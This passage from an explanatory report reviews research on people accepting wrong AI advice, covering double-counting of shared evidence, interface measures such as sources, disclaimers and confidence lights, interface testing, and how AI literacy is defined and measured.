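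These figures do not measure harm in ordinary use. The researchers chose the questions because their model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got them wrong. GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed the hardest question but often answered the others correctly. No one has yet tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right. IBM's online magazine, IBM Think, noted that the paper had not yet been peer-reviewed and that the experiments did not test safeguards such as uncertainty labels.

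### What makes people accept wrong advice

One reason people accept wrong advice is that they pay less attention when failures are rare. If the pharmacy program makes one mistake in 1,000 prescriptions, the pharmacist can look at the kidney results 999 times without changing anything. This explanation fits complacency at work well, and it may also apply to people who approve an AI agent's actions all day. It does not explain the experiments above, where the sessions were short and the advice was wrong in 30%, half or nearly all of the cases. People at work may be less attentive than the participants were, because their systems fail less often.

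Checking advice also takes effort. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who said they enjoyed hard thinking consulted the chatbot less and did better when it was wrong. But effort does not seem to be the whole explanation, because time pressure did not make people accept more wrong advice in the second experiment. Participants with 30 seconds per puzzle followed 72% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 75% for those without a limit, even though the time limit made people less accurate in general.

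A third explanation is that people take fluent language as a sign of competence. 24 Канал's *ChatGPT та Claude можуть послаблювати критичне мислення, виявило дослідження MIT*, a Ukrainian news report, describes research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in which 67 people judged whether news items were genuine. Users of the more directive systems often agreed because the system sounded competent. Sánchez considers fluency a plausible cause of clinicians' errors but finds no direct test of it. Fluency cannot be necessary for such errors, because the mammography system gave only a category and the aneurysm software only marked the scan.

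Marcoccia and colleagues propose that an answer on the screen lowers the threshold at which people feel they know enough to respond. Their results fit this idea, but they acknowledge that participants may simply have trusted the AI, or felt they had less to lose by committing to an answer. The confidence ratings suggest that many participants had few doubts left to override.

### Counting the same evidence twice

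People may also become surer of a wrong answer because an AI agrees with them. Suppose the pharmacist has no initial view on whether two drugs are safe together. A reference article makes safety three times as likely as danger, but the patient's symptoms make danger four times as likely as safety. Taken together, this evidence gives odds of 3 to 4 that the drugs are safe, so she should withhold them.

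She then asks a chatbot, which relied on the same article and answers that the drugs are safe. If she treats this answer as new evidence, she multiplies the odds by three again, which brings them to 9 to 4 in favour of safety, and she dispenses the drugs because she has counted one article twice.

This mistake is called *correlation neglect*. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, a paper mainly from MIT, model it for a choice between two answers. They express the worker's evidence as a number, *H*, which is positive if it favours one answer and negative if it favours the other. The AI's evidence is *A*. (Both are logarithms of odds, so adding them is the same as multiplying the odds in the pharmacy.) A worker who ignores any overlap between the two chooses according to the sign of

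*H* + *βA*

where *β* is her trust in the AI. At *β* = 1 she gives its evidence full weight, and below 1 she discounts it. The overlap, *λ*, is the share of the AI's evidence that she already has. Kong and colleagues show that when

*λ* > 1 − *β*/2

a more capable AI can make her less accurate, because it gives her more evidence to count twice. With full trust, this can happen once more than half of the AI's evidence overlaps with hers. If she gives the AI only half weight, the overlap has to exceed three-quarters. Too little trust can therefore partly protect her from double-counting.

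The average damage in this model can be small. If a worker is right 76% of the time alone and fully trusts an AI that is right 66% of the time and has no information she lacks, her accuracy falls to about 75% by Kong and colleagues' formula. The drop is small because double-counting changes her decision only when her other evidence is nearly strong enough to outweigh what she shares with the AI.

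Kong and colleagues applied the model to existing data on 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-4o or a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8b. AI help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, yet people gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. In simulations, better-calibrated trust raised accuracy by about another 2.6 points with GPT-4o and hardly at all with Llama. The overlap was too small to show clearly how far people neglected it. The paper shows how double-counting could do harm, but the error it measured well was that people underused good advice.

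This seems to conflict with the film experiments, in which people readily gave up their own judgment. One possible explanation is that people accept advice more readily when they don't already have an answer. Kong and colleagues assume a worker who starts with a tentative answer, but few people in the film experiments would have had a view on the colour of an animated turtle. Marcoccia and colleagues note that people usually move only about a third of the way towards a human adviser's opinion. Neither paper tests this explanation.

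### Paying for accuracy

If people accept wrong advice because checking takes effort, paying them to be right should help. Three of the experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues gave some participants 10 cents for each right answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one, with no penalty for declining to answer. The table shows results for participants who had access to AI.

| Experiment | Declined, unpaid | Declined, paid | Correct, unpaid | Correct, paid |
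|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI on request, payment explained once | 1% | 2% | 10% | 17% |
| AI on request, reminder at each question | 2% | 8% | 11% | 16% |
| AI shown automatically, reminder at each question | 1% | 7% | 7% | 14% |

Payment helped, and participants who had a choice consulted the AI less often. But paid participants without AI still did much better. They declined 21% to 41% of the time and were right 27% to 33% of the time.

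Under this scheme, answering is worthwhile for anyone who thinks they are more likely to be right than wrong. In the first of the three experiments, paid participants with AI rated their confidence at 74 out of 100 on average, so answering made sense given what they believed. But they were right 17% of the time and lost about six cents per question, compared with about one cent for paid participants without AI. Raising the reward and the penalty to $10 might persuade more people to check, but anyone who still felt 74% sure would have no reason to decline.

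In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned at once whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, while the others rejected 20%. They also followed its right answers slightly more often (92% against 88%), so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

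The experiment combined payment and feedback, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Feedback may have mattered a good deal, since it could reveal that the chatbot was often wrong. Pharmacists seldom learn so quickly that a dose was wrong. Even with both payment and feedback, participants accepted most of the wrong advice they received.

### When it is rational not to check

Shaw and Nave say that surrender is not inherently irrational, since a person may do best by deferring to a system that is statistically better. A pharmacist who handles 200 prescriptions a day would need ten hours to check them all if each full check took three minutes. Someone who accepts everything from a very reliable program will sometimes accept a mistake, but that alone does not prove she was careless.

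Experiments that concentrate on wrong advice measure the harm of relying on AI but not the benefit. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people were correct 71% of the time when the chatbot was right and 32% when it was wrong. Weighting these results equally gives about 51%, compared with 46% for people working alone, so even a chatbot that was wrong half the time left its users slightly better off on average.

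The argument assumes that users know roughly how often the system is wrong on the kind of question they are asking, but the participants in the film experiments did not. They may have judged the model by its performance on easier questions, which would have been sensible if the researchers had not picked questions it got wrong.

A program's accuracy also doesn't justify skipping checks when a mistake would be severe enough, as the break-even rule for reviewing refunds implies. If the pharmacy program makes one error in 1,000 prescriptions and a £2 check catches half of the errors, checking is worthwhile once an uncaught error would cost more than £4,000. An error with an ordinary skin cream may cost less than that, but an error with a drug that can kill at four times the right dose would cost more. The pharmacist should therefore check prescriptions for dangerous drugs even if the program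 is just as reliable on those as on the rest.

A busy pharmacist saves time by accepting a machine's recommended dose without checking it, but the patient suffers if the dose is wrong. Skipping the check can make sense for her even when it is bad for the patient, especially if her employer judges her by how many prescriptions she completes.

Advice from a machine can also lead many users to make the same mistake. If pharmacists work independently, their mistakes tend to differ, and a colleague who looks at the prescription later has a fair chance of noticing. But if 1,000 pharmacies use the same program and it contains the wrong maximum dose for one drug, they may all get the dose wrong in the same week. A colleague who consults the program will confirm the wrong dose, and the patient will seem to have two opinions when both came from one source. Kong and colleagues model a single worker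 with a single AI, so their results do not show how large this effect would be.

An individual pharmacist may have little reason to look for such an error, because it is very unlikely to affect her next prescription. The program's supplier has much more reason to look, since one correction would protect the patients of all 1,000 pharmacies. Accepting advice unchecked is therefore easiest to defend when someone else is checking the system for all its users.

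## Interfaces and workflows that change reliance

The supplier of a pharmacy program can correct a wrong dose for all users at once, and can also change how the program presents every dose. The program might show a reason for the dose, link to a reference, mark the dose as doubtful, or hide it until the pharmacist has entered her own.

Any of these might lead her to reject more wrong doses, either because she can now tell them from right ones or because she has become more reluctant to accept any dose. In the second case, she will also reject more right doses. An experiment can distinguish the two explanations only if it records how people respond to right advice as well as wrong.

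### Explanations

In theory, an explanation lets users reject AI advice that comes with a bad reason. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2020) tested this on three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions like those in US law school admission tests. About 100 people tried each version of each task. Every version with AI showed the AI's recommendation and confidence, and some added an explanation, such as highlighting the words that supported its answer.

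On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation reached 88%. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over confidence alone on any of the tasks. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

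The researchers also tried a version that presented arguments for the second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their accuracy did not rise. One possible reason is that a person who doubts the AI still has to find the right answer.

Later research treats the use of explanations as a trade-off between effort and benefits. Welzel and Vincent (2026) explain in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* that people rely on AI less when checking its recommendation takes less effort than solving the task themselves. By this account, the words "usual adult dose" next to the patient's kidney results could help the pharmacist, because she would see at once that this patient is not a typical adult. Three paragraphs on how the drug works probably would not help her.

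### Sources and contradictions

Chatbots usually explain their answers without being asked, and many add links to sources. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues separated the effects of explanations and sources in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). They preregistered their experiment, recording the design and analysis plan before collecting data. Each of 308 US adults answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. With each question they saw an answer from "Theta", an invented chatbot that was wrong half the time.

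| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| An explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Links to sources | 73% | 68% |
| Both | 80% | 77% |

People agreed with wrong answers so often partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, whereas sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones.

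When Theta gave a wrong answer with an explanation and sources, people agreed with it about as often as when it gave the answer alone. But their average confidence was higher, at 5.6 out of 7 compared with 4.9.

Showing sources alone led to the most correct answers overall (53%), but this depended on the chatbot, Theta, being wrong half the time. If people behaved the same way with a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, they would get 69% right with sources alone and 74% with sources and an explanation. The best interface may therefore depend on how reliable the system is.

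Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who were offered sources but didn't open any. Those who opened sources spent about twice as long on each question, and they may have been more careful to begin with.

These sources were real, relevant and generally accurate, but Kim and colleagues cite an evaluation that frequently found inaccurate citations in AI search engines. Some participants said that links alone made an answer more credible, so a chatbot that invents references could gain trust it does not deserve. A supplier that adds links therefore needs to check that they support the text beside them.

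A contradiction in an explanation can also help users notice that an answer is wrong. One response from Theta included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave the population of Brazil as 213 million and that of the continent as 430 million. Three of the 12 wrong answers had such contradictions in their explanations. People agreed with those three answers 70% of the time, compared with 83% for wrong answers with consistent explanations.

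The contradictions arose by chance and only in wrong answers, so the experiment cannot show whether people would also reject a right answer because its explanation contained a contradiction. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could highlight contradictions for the user. This looks promising, since most people accepted the wrong answer even when the figures that disproved it were on the screen, but it would need testing on right answers too.

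### Disclaimers, highlighting and hints

An AI system can also warn users that it may be wrong. Welzel and Vincent describe research in which people were less likely to rely on wrong answers that contained phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", although the effect depended on the wording.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) compared two kinds of warning with a third measure that required more effort to get the answer. The researchers gave 400 people two logic questions from law school admission tests and asked them to estimate from photographs how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar. Participants answered each question alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers had selected the advice so that some of it was wrong.

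One group saw the advice unchanged. A second saw it with a disclaimer asking them to verify the information. A third saw it with highlights on words to which the model had assigned a low probability. The fourth saw hints that supported an answer without stating it. The table shows how often people switched to the AI's answer on logic questions where their first answer had differed from it.

| Version of the advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
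|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 66% | 56% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% |
| Hints | 58% | 37% |

The disclaimer was the only measure that significantly improved the ratio of right advice followed to wrong advice followed. This is a surprisingly good result for a single unchanging sentence, and there are reasons to doubt it. The improvement was only just significant (*p* = 0.04), came from one of 36 comparisons in the study's main results, and did not appear in the estimation task. Participants also saw only four pieces of advice. A pharmacist might see the same disclaimer 200 times a day, and Bo and colleagues acknowledge that people may learn to ignore it.

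A specific warning gives people more information they can use. In the skin lesion experiment by Ventura and colleagues, the warning about blurred and rotated images improved calibration, although the experiment tested opinions, not reliance.

Highlighting made people less likely to follow wrong advice. It also seemed to make them less likely to follow right advice, though that difference could be due to chance. One problem is that a model's uncertainty about a word differs from its uncertainty about a fact. It may split its probability between "large" and "big" while assigning a high probability to a wrong number. Participants did not know how the researchers had chosen the highlighted words. They rated the highlighted advice as less accurate and less helpful than the version without highlighting, and said it gave them less confidence.

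People took longer to use the hints. In the estimation task, the hints left out the final calculation, so participants had to do it themselves to learn the number the AI recommended. The share who moved their estimate towards the advice at all fell from 91% to 67% when the advice was good and from 85% to 57% when it was bad. Some people may have decided the calculation was not worth the trouble.

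On the logic questions, people's confidence rose more after they wrongly followed or rejected the AI than after they made the right choice. An interface that offers help only when users feel unsure may therefore miss many of those who need it.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

*Cognitive forcing functions* are features that make people think before they accept advice. The main early experiment on using them with AI is *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Buçinca and colleagues. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI, which was right about the ingredient 75% of the time, offered suggestions with explanations.

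Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. To make others think first, the researchers had them make their own decision before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it. Results did not differ significantly among these three methods. The table shows how well participants picked the ingredient, with the three methods combined.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
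|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's choice when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Cognitive forcing made people less likely to accept wrong suggestions, but hardly changed their overall accuracy. A rough calculation from these averages suggests that when the AI was right, people who saw its suggestion at once were correct about 72% of the time, and those who had to think first about 67%. Those who had to think first therefore appear to have lost on the right suggestions most of what they gained on the wrong ones. When the AI was wrong, they still did much worse than people who had no AI.

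Deciding before seeing the AI's advice only partly protects people from following it when it is wrong. Everyone in Bo and colleagues' experiment had to answer first, yet when the advice was wrong and differed from their own answer, participants who saw it unchanged still switched to it more than half the time. Delays are also hard to accommodate in busy workplaces. A 30-second wait for each of 200 prescriptions would take 100 minutes of a pharmacist's day.

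### The traffic-light trial

A newer approach gives users information about the specific case they are working on. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach in a randomised trial with 72 physicians trained in using AI. An earlier trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, examined whether wrong advice harms the diagnoses of physicians with such training.

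The physicians in the new trial worked on six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in three of the six recommendations. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and a rating and a traffic light for each recommendation.

According to the trial's registration, as reproduced on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, which generated the advice, each rated their confidence in every recommendation. The light was red if the average rating fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%. For example, if ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 85% and the three ratings were 95%, 90% and 40%, the average would be 75% and the light would be red.

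Reviewers scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. The scores covered the diagnoses they considered, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps. Qazi and colleagues report that the group with the traffic light scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The result is encouraging, but the interval is wide and the work is still a preprint.

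The researchers call their measure a nudge, a term that normally means changing how a choice is presented without restricting it. But the traffic light also gave physicians information that the control group did not have, because a red light meant that other models had flagged the recommendation as doubtful. The gain could have come from the colour attracting attention, the reminder that ChatGPT makes mistakes, the second opinion from the other models, or some combination of these.

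A trial with more groups could separate these effects. One group could see only ChatGPT's general accuracy, and another could see the models' ratings in plain text without colours. If plain text worked as well as the coloured light, hospitals should spend their money on better checking and worry less about the light's design.

The average score also combines cases with correct and incorrect recommendations. The overall gain could have come from physicians rejecting more of the planted errors, or from a reassuring light helping them make better use of correct advice.

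The method's greatest weakness is that the checking models may share the error. In this trial, people inserted the errors, so even GPT-5.1 was checking mistakes it had not made. In ordinary use, it would be checking its own mistakes, and whatever led it to the wrong diagnosis could also lead it to approve that diagnosis. The other two models come from different companies, but they may have been trained on many of the same texts.

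A false green light could do more harm than no light. In an example without orange lights, suppose physicians accept 70% of wrong recommendations with no light, 40% with a red light and 90% with a green one. If the light turns red for 70 of 100 wrong recommendations, physicians accept 28 of those and 27 of the other 30, or 55 in total, compared with 70 without a light. If the models share most of the errors and the light turns red for only 20, physicians accept 8 of those and 72 of the rest, or 80 in total.

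In general, let *b* be the share of wrong advice that people accept without a light, *r* the share they accept under red and *g* the share under green. The light reduces the number of accepted errors only if the share of errors it flags is greater than

(*g* − *b*) / (*g* − *r*)

In the example, this is 0.2 / 0.5, or 40%. A hospital could test whether its light meets this standard on mistakes the model has actually made. It could also add a check that does not depend on a language model, such as comparing a recommended drug with the patient's recorded allergies.

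### Why rejecting wrong advice often costs right advice

One way to understand these results is that the pharmacist judges how plausible each dose is and accepts any dose above a threshold. A measure that makes her more cautious raises the threshold, so she rejects more wrong doses but also more right ones. To reject only the wrong ones, she needs something that makes wrong doses look less plausible than right ones.

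Of the measures tested, showing sources has the best evidence of helping people accept correct AI answers and reject wrong ones. Pointing out contradictions may also help, as may a traffic-light indicator if the checks behind it are good. The disclaimer seemed to help on one task but not the other. Highlighting and hints mainly lowered acceptance overall, and explanations mainly raised it.

Cognitive forcing adds no information, so it can improve a person's judgement only by getting them to use knowledge they already have. This may be how it helped people find the right ingredient when the AI was wrong. People without AI got almost half of those questions right, so many participants probably had the knowledge to do better than the AI. Cognitive forcing should help the pharmacist if she can read the kidney results herself, but do little for a patient asking a chatbot about the same drug.

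Lower acceptance can still be worthwhile, depending on how often the advice is right and how much harm each kind of mistake does. In Bo and colleagues' logic task, highlighting made participants 14 percentage points less likely to follow right advice and 18 points less likely to follow wrong advice. If these figures are accurate and the AI is right in 95 of 100 cases where it and a user disagree, highlighting would lead the user to reject about 13 more pieces of right advice and follow about one fewer piece of wrong advice. Highlighting would then be worthwhile only if following wrong advice did about 15 times as much harm as rejecting right advice. That could be true of advice about a dangerous drug, but is unlikely for a restaurant recommendation.

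Sometimes the aim is for people to accept fewer of an AI's suggestions. Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026), in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, had 149 people in India and the United States write short texts, such as a description of a favourite food, with an AI that suggested wording. Some first saw a chart of values attributed to the AI, which reduced the share of their final text that came from the AI by 20% on average.

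A description of someone's favourite food has no right answer, so using less of the AI's wording isn't under-reliance in the usual sense. But most of the AI's suggestions were neutral with respect to the values in the chart, so participants seem to have become more reluctant to use its wording in general, not just the suggestions that carried those values.

Users may dislike measures that protect them. All three measures that Bo and colleagues tested made people rate the advice as less helpful. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people found the system more complex when it made them think first, although they did not like it significantly less. Participants who trusted and liked the AI more also tended to do worse when it was wrong. A supplier that asks users which of two interfaces they prefer could easily choose the one that misleads them more.

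### Testing an interface before release

The same measure can help in one task and fail in another, so a supplier needs to test its own interface with the people who will use it. The basic method is to include known errors among realistic cases and count how often people accept wrong advice and how often they reject right advice. The same method works for prompts to approve an AI agent's action.

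Suppose the pharmacy supplier wants to know whether a new screen, which shows the source of each dose next to the patient's kidney results, is better than the old one. It recruits 120 pharmacists and randomly assigns 60 to each screen. Each pharmacist handles 40 prescriptions, invented so that no patient is at risk, and four of the suggested doses are wrong.

The test should use errors that the program has actually made, because invented ones may be too easy for pharmacists to spot and for any automatic checks on the screen to catch. The supplier should also include a few errors that it knows the automatic checks miss, to see what pharmacists do when every signal on the screen is wrong.

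In the experiments by Kim and colleagues and by Qazi and colleagues, half of the advice was wrong. This provides plenty of data, but it may make people more suspicious than they would be at work. A test with one error in 1,000 prescriptions would be realistic but would take far too long. Four errors in 40 prescriptions is still unrealistically high, so the supplier should treat the results as a comparison between the two screens, not as a forecast of how many errors pharmacists will catch.

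Some pharmacists could also do the task without suggested doses, to test whether the program makes people worse at the cases it gets wrong, as the AI did in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment. The supplier could also record how long people take and what they click on. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) identifies five patterns of behaviour that correspond to overreliance on chatbots, and presents them as a first step towards detecting it as it happens. Such records may help explain a result, but the supplier would still need to count the mistakes.

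Suppose the results are as follows.

| | Old screen | New screen |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong doses accepted | 60% | 45% |
| Right doses rejected | 5% | 8% |

Each group made 240 decisions about wrong doses, so the margin of error on the 15-point improvement is about 9 points either way. The true margin is somewhat larger because each pharmacist made four of those decisions.

The supplier then has to apply these rates to the number of errors it expects in real use. If one dose in 100 is wrong, 10,000 prescriptions contain 100 wrong doses and 9,900 correct ones. The new screen would stop 15 more errors, but pharmacists would also question 297 more correct doses. If each of those questions requires a five-minute call to the doctor, the calls would take about 25 hours, or about 1 hour and 40 minutes for each additional error stopped.

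The supplier might decide that only dangerous drugs justify this burden, and limit the new screen to those. It would then need to repeat the test on those drugs alone, because pharmacists may already be checking them more carefully, leaving the new screen fewer errors to prevent.

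## AI literacy: meaning, measurement and legal duty

A better interface protects only the people who use it. Governments and employers also want users to know more about AI, whichever tool they use. But AI literacy is such a broad aim that two courses with the same title can teach quite different things.

### Four definitions

Duri Long and Brian Magerko published an influential definition of AI literacy in 2020. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (Hossain, 2026) summarises it as a set of competencies that let people understand how AI works, evaluate it critically, and communicate and collaborate with it. In 2021, Ng and colleagues divided AI literacy into knowing and understanding AI, using and applying it, evaluating and creating it, and dealing with ethical issues, which Long and Magerko had emphasised less.

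The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. The definition applies to providers (roughly, developers), deployers and people affected by AI, such as a patient whose hospital uses AI to read their scan.

The European Commission and the OECD developed the AI Literacy Framework for Primary and Secondary Education. Its 2025 draft describes the knowledge, skills and attitudes pupils need in a world influenced by AI, and groups them into four areas: engaging with AI, creating with AI, managing AI and designing AI.

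| Definition | Mostly about safety | Mostly about employability | Mostly about ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and Magerko | Understanding AI and evaluating it critically | Communicating and collaborating with AI | Less prominent |
| Ng and colleagues | Understanding and evaluating AI | Using, applying and creating AI | Ethical issues |
| EU AI Act | Awareness of risks and possible harm | Awareness of opportunities | Awareness of rights and obligations |
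| School framework (2025 draft) | Judging output and deciding what to hand over to AI | Creating with AI and designing it | Weighing ethical implications |

This grouping is not part of the definitions themselves, and some parts fit more than one column. Someone who is good at instructing a chatbot may get more work done and also receive fewer wrong answers. But knowledge that belongs in one column may not help with another. A doctor who knows not to paste patient records into a public chatbot prevents harm to patients' privacy, but this knowledge does not help her notice a wrong dose.

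Tadimalla, Cary and colleagues (2025) argue in *Comprehensive AI Literacy* that teaching people to operate AI tools is displacing critical and ethical reasoning about them. They cite a US executive order of April 2025 on AI in education, which they read as serving workforce readiness, national competitiveness and economic growth. A course designed for those purposes could achieve them without making students better at rejecting wrong AI output.

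### The legal citation

Suppose a housing adviser at a charity, who understands language models well, asks one for court cases that support a tenant. The model names a case, with a court and a year, and the adviser has to decide whether the case exists.

The adviser knows from general AI literacy that language models produce plausible text and sometimes invent sources. That is a good reason to check the model's citations, but it applies equally to all of them. If the model lists ten cases, one of them invented, and each takes six minutes to look up, the adviser has to spend an hour checking all ten.

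Knowing how this particular tool tends to fail could shorten the work. If colleagues have found that the decisions it invents are nearly always attributed to lower courts, and three of the ten are lower-court decisions, the adviser can check those first and will probably find the false one within 18 minutes. However, the supplier may change the tool next month, and the pattern may change too.

Expertise in housing law also helps because a specialist might recognise seven of the ten cases at once, or see that a supposed ruling contradicts settled law. A harder problem is that a real case may not support the argument the model attaches to it. Anyone with access to a legal database can check that a case exists, but deciding what it means for the tenant takes legal knowledge.

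In Lee and See's terms, general AI literacy can make the adviser's trust better calibrated, and knowledge of the tool can make it more specific. Neither is enough to judge a citation the adviser cannot look up. This fits the evidence from medicine, where wrong advice misled physicians trained in AI but, in one simulation, hardly affected advanced radiology trainees.

In *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, Tzortzatou Nanopoulou (2026) defines AI literacy specifically for healthcare. The definition includes recognising invented output, knowing when a model is being used outside the conditions it was validated for, and interpreting statistics on its accuracy. This is closer to what a clinician needs than a general definition, but a clinician could have all these skills and still not know the right treatment.

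### Three ways to measure it

Most AI literacy questionnaires ask people to rate themselves. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) reviews several of them. One widely used example, the Scale for the Assessment of Non-Experts' AI Literacy (SNAIL), has 31 items on technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical application. The review supports using such scales to find out where people feel unsure or whether a course has changed how they see themselves, but opposes using them to certify proficiency, because respondents may be overconfident or underconfident.

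Knowledge tests of AI literacy use questions that have right answers. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, developed one with 25 multiple-choice questions. Some are about AI, such as which technology is its main enabler and whether an algorithm trained on correct data can still be biased. Others are about online security, such as the purpose of a data standard for payment cards. The researchers also used a second test, for which they asked Claude and ChatGPT to write one question on each of the 17 competencies that Long and Magerko had identified. A person could do well on either test and still believe that a court case invented by an AI system was real.

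The third method is to watch people work with an AI system and record what they check, change and accept. It comes closest to measuring what matters for safety, especially if some of the output is wrong, but it takes the most effort and the results may apply only to that task.

People's ratings of their own AI literacy often don't match how they perform. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students' ratings of their own skills predicted neither how they managed their use of a language model nor how well they did on a science task. *How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) also reports a mismatch between self-ratings and objective measures. *The Pedagogy of AI Mistakes* (2026) found that students who rated themselves higher tended to score lower on a five-question test (*r* = −0.39), but this could easily be due to chance (*p* ≈ 0.21). The two figures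 together imply a sample of only about a dozen students.

The methods give different results partly because people who know little about a subject may not know how much there is to know. The methods also measure different things. For example, a student may know that chatbots invent sources and accurately rate herself as well informed, but still not check the sources in her essay because it is due in an hour.

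Measurement error also weakens the link. In the standard formula,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

where reliability runs from 0 to 1. If a questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8 and a five-question test only 0.5, then even a perfect relationship would appear as a correlation of about 0.63. Short tests therefore exaggerate the disagreement, though measurement error of this kind cannot turn a strong positive relationship into a negative one.

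An employer that wants to know whether staff will catch errors in AI output should test them on output that contains errors. Self-ratings can help the employer decide whom to invite to a course, but they are poor evidence that the course worked.

### Literacy and willingness to use AI

Most people expect those who know more about AI to want to use it more. In four surveys by Tully and colleagues, 64% to 74% of respondents predicted this, as did all 36 executives they asked at a European insurance company.

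Their seven studies mostly found the opposite. In one, 234 undergraduates took the 25-question test and then rated how much they would use a chatbot for four writing assignments, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (submitting its text unchanged). Each additional correct answer was associated with a 0.05-point drop in willingness, or about half a point for ten more correct answers. In a separate study of 401 adults, those with lower scores reported using AI tools more often over the previous six months.

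In a study of 1,000 people, those with lower AI literacy scores rated AI as less capable and feared its effects more, yet were slightly more interested in using it. Tully and colleagues favour the explanation that AI seems more magical to people who do not know how it works.

The pattern also depended on the task. In the last study, with 1,006 people, those with lower AI literacy had a stronger preference for AI over a human on tasks that seemed to need distinctly human qualities, such as emotion or humour. On other tasks, the more literate people preferred AI.

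Willingness to use AI is different from overreliance. None of these results shows that less literate people accept more wrong answers, and a student who avoids chatbots altogether may be missing useful help. Tully and colleagues also measured literacy without trying to change it, so their results don't show whether teaching people about AI would make them use it less.

Hossain's survey of 382 undergraduates suggests that literacy may have more to do with how people use AI than how much. Students' scores on a literacy questionnaire were associated with how they reported relying on AI, while their beliefs about its value and difficulty were associated with how much they reported relying on it. The most deliberate and critical users scored lowest on the survey's measures of success. Hossain attributes this to the wording of the questions, which asked what students had achieved with AI, so those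 who had done more of the work themselves scored lower.

### Literacy and overconfidence

In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) studied whether people know how well they are doing when they use AI. They gave 246 US adults 20 logic questions from the Law School Admission Test and required them to consult ChatGPT-4o at least once on each one.

Participants got 13.0 questions right on average but thought they had got 16.5 right. They were correct to think that AI helped them, since a larger group who had answered the same questions without AI in an earlier study averaged 9.5. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.7.

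People with higher AI literacy judged their own performance less accurately, and this finding attracted the most attention. Participants filled in the SNAIL questionnaire at the end, and the table shows how its three parts correlated with other results.

| Part of SNAIL | Overestimation of own score | Average confidence | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical understanding | 0.21 | 0.13 | −0.06 |
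| Critical appraisal | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Practical application | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.06 |

Only technical understanding correlated with overestimation to a statistically significant degree. The correlation was 0.21, so technical understanding accounted for about 4% of the variation in overestimation between participants. Fernandes and colleagues advise caution because the correlations are small. None of the three parts was related to how well a participant's confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

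SNAIL is also a self-rating, so someone inclined to think well of themselves may report both a good understanding of AI and a high score on the logic test, without either belief causing the other. The study shows that people who say they understand AI tend to be a little more overconfident. Researchers would need a knowledge test to find out whether this is also true of people who actually understand it.

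AI literacy may also be too technical to help people work well with AI, as Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, suggests in Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*. This reading is plausible and fits the legal citation example, but the correlations are too weak to establish it.

Tully and colleagues' findings on people with low AI literacy and Fernandes and colleagues' findings on people with high AI literacy can both be true. The same person can rate their own knowledge highly, score badly on a test, use AI eagerly and overestimate the results. Testing this would mean measuring self-rated and actual knowledge in the same people.

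### The duty in EU law

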